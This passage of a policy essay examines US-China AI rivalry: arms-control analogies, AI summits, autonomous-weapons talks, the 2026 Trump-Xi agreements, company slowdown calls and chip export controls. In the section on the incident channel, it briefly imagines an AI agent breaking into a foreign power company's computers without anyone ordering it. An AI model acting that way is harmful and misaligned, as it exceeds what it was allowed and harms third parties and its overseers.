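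The same history also makes it easier to discuss opposite proposals. Hatz mentions calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and for a government effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An agency would restrain a race, while a Manhattan-style effort would probably speed it up. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* observes that reasoning by analogy has the same weaknesses whether the decision is where to take a date or whether to invade Iraq.

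### Opposite lessons from the same past

Ferguson compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears a crisis over Taiwan, and to prevent it he wants the United States and China to agree on arms control now and to stop models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading to others. He compares the AI companies to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*, who fight over a new and lucrative drugs market, and wants them to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

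Ferguson's case depends on whether a country that is behind will accept limits. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union waited until it had caught up, but expects China's weakness to make it negotiate sooner. Japan's example supports him. In the 1922 naval treaty, Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States because it feared falling further behind. But the treaty let Japan keep a powerful navy, whereas the Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb and the United States with the knowledge of how to build one. China is more likely to accept limits like Japan's than limits like those the Soviet Union was offered.

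China may also prefer to wait. Anthropic estimates that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, far less than the four years the American nuclear monopoly lasted. A short lead gives the country behind less reason to make concessions, but it also gives the leader a reason to make a deal before its advantage disappears.

Ferguson's comparison of warheads with reactors is less useful than some of his other nuclear comparisons. He warns about how people use powerful technologies by noting that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors. But one reactor can power a large city, so comparing the totals is a poor way to judge which use has mattered more.

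In an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, translated in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt use the history of empires to argue that a great power can rarely afford technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare together. This gives the United States and China a financial reason to limit the race, much like the one that brought the naval powers to Washington in 1921. The introduction to the Chinese version warns that calling China an empire reflects Western ideological bias. Readers in Beijing may therefore take the analogy as an accusation, even if American readers see it as a case for restraint.

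Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite conclusion from history. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke later agreements, while democracies responded slowly and their own laws bound them to comply. They expect China to cheat in the same way. They also argue that arms control means counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, engineers and electricity. They want the United States to deny these inputs to China and its partners while developing its own AI as fast as it can.

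The argument that compliance would be unequal is strong. Courts, journalists and employees could expose an American company that broke a limit, and a Chinese company would face less of this scrutiny. An agreement that relied on each government's word would therefore favour China. But the Treaty of Versailles is a poor guide to a negotiated limit, because the victors imposed it on Germany and did not accept the same restrictions.

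Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also requires keeping track of hardware. They say computing power cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want strict export controls on the chips that provide it. They concede that some chips get past the present controls, and cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips. Export controls can still be useful if they only slow a rival down, whereas a treaty has to detect most serious cheating, so verifying a treaty is harder. But any improvement in tracing chips would help with both.

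They also warn about Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civil nuclear technology under international oversight. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good reason to be cautious about offering advanced AI in exchange for joining an agreement, but it is not an argument against limits that involve no transfer of technology.

In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding prefers less warlike precedents: the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, Britain's regulation of embryo research and the early governance of the internet. She argues from these cases that politics and public debate can steer a technology as it develops.

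The space treaty is the closest of these cases to an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the Moon while they were competing to land there. But they gave up little of military value, since missiles could still pass through space and spy satellites remained legal.

Separate national rules are not enough to start an arms race, as the regulation of embryo research shows. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this limit law in 1990. Germany passed a much stricter law the same year. This difference caused nothing like an arms race, because neither country feared that the other's embryo research would leave it defenceless. Separate rules become dangerous when one country's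 lead threatens another, as it may with frontier AI but not with most ordinary uses of the technology.

### One central body or several

Even governments that agreed on common rules would have to decide who should run them. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp studied this choice in 2020 by looking at how earlier international regimes had worked. A central body has more political influence and spares governments from following many sets of talks, which matters most to small countries. It can also be slow and brittle, and a powerful member or industry may capture it.

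The history of trade talks shows why size and centralisation can be a problem. In 1947, 23 countries took about seven months to finish the first round of tariff cuts under the GATT. The Uruguay Round, with more than 120 countries, took over seven years. It created the World Trade Organization, whose central court of appeal stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

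Scattered institutions have different weaknesses. Governments can go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body suits them best. In the 1980s, the United States and other rich countries moved negotiations over patents and copyright from a specialised UN agency into the trade talks, where they had more leverage. Separate bodies can also undermine each other's goals, as when the ozone treaty encouraged substitutes that warmed the climate.

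Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. Forum shopping can be useful if it lets countries bypass a stalled body. They expected fragmentation to continue for some time and advised watching whether the separate institutions coordinated.

Many later writers favour several overlapping institutions. Hatz finds that critics of an "IAEA for AI" cite both the agency's difficulties with enforcement and the differences between software and uranium. Some proposals instead combine features of different organisations, such as nuclear inspections, the scientific reports of the UN climate panel and the safety standards of the civil aviation agency. These tasks do not need the same members, since a scientific panel benefits from including almost every country, while inspections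 of frontier AI could begin with the few that build it.

The strongest argument for decentralised governance is that nobody yet knows which safety rules work. If countries try different rules, they can compare the results and copy what succeeds, whereas a mistake in a single global rule would affect everyone. Separate bodies also spread power. Dasdan warns that putting all the most advanced AI development into one international project could make that project's control permanent, which might be worse than the problem the project was meant to solve.

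Industry bodies can work too, at least within one country. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Ferguson quotes Andy Hall's view that such systems need expert independent assessment, broad membership, serious consequences for staying out, and regulators, insurers or courts to back them up. Companies in two rival countries don't share a regulator or court that could do this.

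In an AI race, the number of institutions governing AI matters less than whether one limit binds all the leading competitors. The League of Nations, despite being a large organisation, never got its members to accept general limits on their armed forces, while the naval powers agreed on binding limits in 1922 without creating any organisation to run them. The United States and China could likewise agree on a limit for frontier AI and leave most other rules to separate national and international bodies.

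Overlapping bodies would undermine such a limit if each country could choose the body with the most lenient interpretation. Dodge and Hochberg already see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a rival to the British and American institutes that test advanced models. The United States and China could keep these separate bodies and still agree in advance on one set of measurements for deciding whether either had broken the limit.

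## AI rules and AI competition among states, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the United States and China have endorsed several joint statements on AI, but none of them limits how either country may build frontier models. Governments have agreed most easily on research, principles and emergency contacts, and have usually refused anything that would bind their own companies or armed forces.

### The summits and the United Nations

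Four international summits produced the best-known statements:

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To study the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, including Zhipu from China | To set their own limits on acceptable risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To pursue open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
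| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | To cooperate voluntarily, mainly on spreading access to AI |

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In response, they agreed only to share research and meet again. The summit also led Britain and the United States to set up institutes that later tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

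The companies' promise at Seoul came closest to a common rule. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. American and Chinese developers made the same promise, but each chose its own level and none faced a penalty for breaking it. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google said it was keeping them, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

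In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States refused to sign a statement that China accepted. Britain also refused, but its complaint was that the text was too vague about global governance and did not address national security enough. A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which it could do while still rejecting global governance of AI because the commitments were voluntary.

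The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and, in July, a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, both without a vote. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the experts by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

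Neither body can bind governments, and the Assembly restricted both to non-military AI. The panel might still make cooperation easier if it narrowed the disagreement about when AI becomes dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated much better when they knew where the threshold for disaster lay. But the governments with the leading developers would have to trust the panel's findings, and the American vote suggests that the United States may not.

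### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, diplomats have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Many countries favour banning the weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest.

In 2023 the convention's members asked a working group to draft the elements of an agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. Even if the conference accepted every element, governments would still have to turn them into a treaty and ratify it.

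Most countries want faster progress on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 of them backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A year later, the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution. The Assembly can pass resolutions without the support of the main military powers, but a treaty they did not join would do little about a race between them.

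A separate series of meetings on military AI has lost support from the great powers. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the next meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the joint declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

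The United States and China had already reached one narrow agreement in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. Neither had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, so the promise probably required little change from them. It may still help if either government is later tempted to automate its nuclear forces to save time.

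### Trump, Xi and "super intelligence"

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. On September 24, the day of their talks in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the meeting, so Trump's description of the Chinese position was at best incomplete.

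The White House published the results late the next day. The two governments had created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss AI's risks and benefits, and planned a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to systems cleverer than people. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising another exchange by November, which seemed to refer to the presidents' next meeting. If so, the first planned follow-up was a conversation between leaders with many other subjects to cover, not a working session of specialists.

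The AI safety channel is the best-documented result. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced it, along with faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Nobody has publicly defined an AI incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the US-China incident channel or what each side would have to report. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

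Such a channel could make a crisis less dangerous without slowing the build-up. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers without anyone ordering it to. The US government could quickly tell the Chinese government that this was an accident and help stop it. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe this, and a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The Cold War hotline had similar limits, and American and Soviet arsenals continued to grow after it opened.

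American officials did not want the talks to lead to common rules. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Trump repeated the point at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told leaders AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In his meeting with Trump, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*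 (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches to AI governance.

Xi's statement was more favourable to common rules, but it was easy to make. China is behind in frontier AI, so a limit that slowed both countries could help it catch up or at least stop it from falling further behind. Xi did not propose a specific limit in Xinhua's account. A detailed Chinese offer that included inspections of Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that Beijing would accept restraint.

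Trump then seemed to soften his position. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what they would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Favouring minimum guardrails is compatible with opposing robust regulation if the guardrails require very little.

The most important claim about the Shenzhen meeting came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

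These are three different promises. The first would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the last would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. The narrowest version would hardly affect self-guiding drones like those in Ukraine and would require little change from the Pentagon, whose existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

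Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. State media often leave things out, so Bessent may still be right, but China had an obvious reason to publicise an agreement that matched Xi's call for human control. A week later, neither government had explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

| Date | Reported agreement | Basis |
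|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Published accounts from both governments |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Announcements by both governments |
| November 2026 | Unspecified minimum guardrails | Trump's television interview |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

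None of these is a treaty, and only the channel would give either government a new way to act. Bessent did not describe the military promise as a way to slow the race, and he said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead over China. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported on December 5 that Trump had told Fox News Xi would attend. AsiaOne expects them to address unfinished tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. A common AI limit seems unlikely because the American hosts have asked the G20 to leave AI governance alone, but the two presidents could still define what counts as an incident or put the military promise in writing.

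### The companies' call to slow down

Some AI company leaders asked for the race to slow before their governments did. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a pace that safety research could match, and the leaders of OpenAI and other companies made new commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats his call and their commitments as part of a single proposed slowdown.

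The proposal fits models of racing companies, in which leaders can sincerely want a common limit and still race as hard as they can when there isn't one. They could also support a limit because it would keep out newer competitors, so their support does not show that any particular limit is good.

Antitrust law makes such a deal harder because it normally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported on September 18 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

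The White House Accord followed on September 29. It included safety audits but no limit on the speed of development. An auditor might find a dangerous flaw that a company had missed or ignored, but a company that passed its audit would still gain by developing the next model first, and might have to cut its own preparation time to do so.

Audits could be more useful if they also gave companies the early news of a rival's progress that Fudenberg and Koh's pacing depends on. Auditors would have to measure progress inside a company before it released a model, then share enough of the results to inform its competitors. Auditors who only told the government whether a finished model was safe would not provide this news.

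Any purely American arrangement would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. American companies can use this to argue against strict limits, but it matters less for a short delay than for one long enough for China to catch up.

### Three sets of rules

The United States, China and the European Union regulate AI in quite different ways:

| | Main approach | Most important rules for frontier AI | Military AI |
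|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary federal arrangements and some state laws | Voluntary submission of powerful models before release; California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Separate Pentagon policy |
| China | Detailed rules for services offered to the public | Security assessments, registration and labels on AI-generated content | Outside the rules for public services |
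| European Union | One broad law based on risk | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | Excluded from the AI Act |

The last column weakens the case for a simple link between separate rules and an arms race. The EU could make its law much stricter or abolish it without changing what European armies may build. The Council of Europe treaty also lets governments exclude activities that protect national security. Armed forces do not currently choose between these three systems, though different civilian rules could still affect military power by slowing military suppliers.

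European law also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that uses one set of safety tests for all its customers may follow European requirements in the United States too, so one government's rule can partly take effect in other countries without a treaty. This works only while companies value European customers more than the freedom they would gain by leaving the European market.

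Different methods can also hide similar aims, as Turobov's Cambridge team found in the 1,041 policy documents it studied. Concerns about frontier risks also overlap across countries. In September 2025, China published a revised AI safety framework that included the risk of people losing control of advanced systems, which British and American researchers had warned about for years.

This is good evidence against the idea that countries with separate rules must want incompatible things. It also helps negotiators, because governments that use similar definitions can compare test results more easily. But two governments can both worry about losing control of AI and still each refuse to stop first. Neither the Cambridge documents nor the summit statements give them a reason to trust each other.

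### Whether rivalry loosened safety rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead of a rival. He thinks the sacrifice fails because the lead it is meant to protect does not last, and cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that weak oversight makes it easier for enemies to misuse AI.

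His argument about the short lead is less convincing now than it was in 2025. A small gap in general scores can hide a large gap in a single ability, and Mythos gave the United States a hacking capability that China lacked. But his wider claim, that each country loosens its rules because it fears the other, can be tested against recent history.

American federal policy fits the prediction best. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and three days later made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. In December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and said the country was in a race with adversaries. The clearest case is the postponed order of May 2026, which he linked directly to America's lead over China.

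There were other motives too. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump would probably have revoked it even without a Chinese competitor. Companies affected by regulation also had commercial reasons to oppose it, and citing competition with China let them argue against it on patriotic grounds.

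The EU has also moved towards lighter rules. In February 2025, the European Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. That November, it proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. European leaders mostly cited competitiveness and the burden on business, and the Commission also noted that the necessary technical standards were late. The pressure came more from economic competition, including with the United States, than from fear of a military threat.

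China is harder to fit into this account. Its government softened its draft rules on generative AI before they took effect in August 2023, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. But it later required labels on AI-generated content and added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, while its companies were trying to catch up with American ones. The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason for strict rules, since they help it control political speech, but competition still did not prevent the government from adding them.

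Race arguments have also failed in the United States. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed block on state AI laws from a budget bill, although Ted Cruz and other supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. California then passed its law on frontier AI. The threat of China therefore seems to have made deregulation easier where the president already favoured it, but did not overcome strong opposition in Congress or the states.

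The record partly supports Abiri's prediction and the idea that a race can fragment the rules, but it is much weaker evidence that fragmented rules caused the race. Differences between American and Chinese safety law did not create the rivalry that Trump cited.

### Whether any agreement slowed the race

Companies have shown no sign of restraining their spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together raised their capital spending from about $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. None of the texts from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, held during these years, limited spending, even though it mattered most to the pace of the race. The increase is therefore not evidence that governments broke their promises.

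The effect on releases is harder to judge. The British and American testing institutes told developers about dangerous flaws, which may have delayed some models or improved their safeguards. But competition continued to shorten testing times, as Brundage describes. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November 2026, within two months of their leaders' calls to slow down and of the White House Accord. Two months is too short to judge an audit system, and nobody knows whether the releases would have come even sooner without it.

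Armed forces have adopted AI faster since the first summits. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract contained similar protections, but critics doubted they were as strong.

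A government that can replace a reluctant supplier has less reason to accept the supplier's limits. The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department took place within one country and involved companies subject to the same laws, so differences between national AI rules cannot explain it. An agreement between the United States and China would have helped Anthropic only if it had covered the uses the company refused to allow.

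### Racing under one government

Competition between American companies is the strongest evidence from this period that fragmented governance is not the only cause of racing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all subject to US law, but they still compete to release the best model, hire the same researchers and win the same customers.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were pushing ahead. Those competitors included Chinese companies, but Anthropic's closest rivals were American.

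Someone who blames fragmented governance for racing could answer that these companies have no common rule, even though they share a government. The United States has no federal law that limits the speed or risk of frontier development, so each company sets its own pace, much like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. On this view, the American race supports the claim that the lack of a common rule causes racing, and shows that such a rule can be missing within a country as well as between countries.

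This answer is right about the mechanism, but it changes what governments should do. The US government could impose a limit on its own companies without a treaty, foreign inspectors or trusting China. If the limit slowed American companies and China did not catch up quickly, the United States could have addressed most of the danger from the current race on its own. If Chinese companies soon took the lead, the case for an international limit would be much stronger.

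Fear of China helps explain why Washington has not tried to bind American companies, so international rivalry can sustain a domestic race without having caused it. Domestic politics, company lobbying and the hope of economic growth also discourage binding rules. A treaty with China would remove one argument against such rules, but Congress or the president would still have to decide to impose them.

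## Chip export controls and national AI programmes

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, but each restricts exports that the other needs to build it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, while China restricts exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons) and other minerals that chipmakers need.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

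The first broad US controls set limits on how fast a chip could compute and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, and a year later the US government changed the limits to cover those too.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
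| August 2023 | | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to Nvidia's redesigned chips | |
| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory chips and about 140 more companies | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US a day later |
| January 2025 | Announces a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule | |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and restricts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
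| October 2025 | | Adds five more rare earths and covers foreign products containing Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspends some recent measures | Suspends the October controls |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for the more powerful H200 case by case | |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

China's December 2024 ban responded directly to a chip rule. But its April 2025 licences followed President Trump's tariffs, so not every Chinese measure is part of a contest over AI.

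The diffusion rule would have let 18 close allies buy chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

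Late in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Officials licensed more than 879,000 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

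The rule of November 2026 addresses a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres with chips that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 760 H200 chips, based on their published performance, while training a frontier model takes many thousands. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying American-owned customers.

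China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But about a week later, China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). It had already extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls to January 10 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April 2025 licences, which cover metals used in missiles and electric cars, remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

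### How far the controls limit Chinese computing power

Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese government was holding back the imports, so the small number is not evidence of weak demand. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November while Chinese companies wanted more computing power.

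That number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25. That would be about 70,000 chips at roughly $35,000 each, a price from the unofficial Chinese market a year earlier. The rest of the stockpile, if it exists, may be chips Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold.

Prices are better evidence of demand. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

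Many restricted chips get through anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, or about a million chips if each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, republished as *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), found $3.2 billion worth of projects involving restricted Nvidia chips. That figure includes the cost of buildings, and some of the projects are only planned.

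The controls have therefore made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting off the supply. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a problem for his company and money was not. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 per cent. Export controls do not explain the whole gap, because American companies also spend far more on data centres.

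Since the United States began licensing the H200, Beijing has been at least as large an obstacle to Chinese buyers as Washington. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 of the chips, and wanted companies to train models on them but run finished models on Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Three months later, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

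### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines have opposite effects on Chinese producers. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei money and customers who help improve its products. But without the best machines, Huawei and its suppliers struggle to make enough chips.

Both effects are visible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and James describes Chinese chips taking over the home market. In June 2025, however, Kessler estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, at most a third of the reported Hong Kong stockpile.

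China's drive for chip self-sufficiency began before the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a second round in 2019. The third round, in May 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. The controls may explain some of that increase, but China was already raising its spending before they were introduced.

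The H200 licences are a partial test of whether fear of losing access drives Chinese self-reliance. If it does, an offer of better chips should have weakened that drive, but Beijing limited imports to protect its own industry. Perhaps China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever the United States did. Or Beijing may no longer trust American supply, since Washington had restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In that case, lifting controls may not undo the distrust they created.

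### Security and mutual dependence

The case for export controls is strong because computing power is one of the few things frontier AI needs that a government can withhold. A country that denies its rival chips can slow the rival's military and civilian AI without trusting it or waiting for an agreement. Controls can do this even if some chips get through, and a longer lead makes it easier for the leader to pause development.

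Supporters of export controls want the same limits on rented chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) quotes Representative Michael Lawler calling remote access "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. His bill to extend them to remote access had already passed the House.

One objection to the controls is commercial. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. Nvidia would profit from keeping that market, but that does not make him wrong that American companies lose revenue and influence. Selling chips could also keep Chinese developers dependent on American software, though it would give them more computing power in the meantime.

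A more serious objection is that controls create a security dilemma. The United States sees them as protection against a military rival, while China sees them as an attempt to keep it behind. Each new control gives China another reason to build an industry that the United States cannot restrict. Mulder argues that sanctions had a similar effect in the 1930s, though China has so far sought self-sufficiency through investment rather than conquest. Taiwan could still be an exception, and China has less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if it cannot buy their best chips.

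Mutual dependence has restrained both governments to some extent. After China expanded its rare-earth controls in October 2025, each side suspended some of its newest measures within about a month. In November 2026, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. His remark is direct evidence that fear of a rupture can hold back a trade measure. But mutual dependence did not slow AI development, and it gives both countries a reason to find other suppliers, which will weaken the restraint once they have found them.

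### Sovereign AI

Countries outside this rivalry worry that either power could cut them off. Many have responded with programmes for "sovereign AI", in which a government tries to make sure its country owns or controls some of the models, chips and data centres it relies on. The diffusion rule gave them good reason to worry, because it would have capped chip sales even to some EU and NATO members.

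The programmes differ in cost and in what they try to control:

- The European Union plans AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, puts the cost at €30 billion and finds that most of it has no funding yet.
- India approved a five-year AI mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. It pays for shared computing power, Indian models and training for workers.
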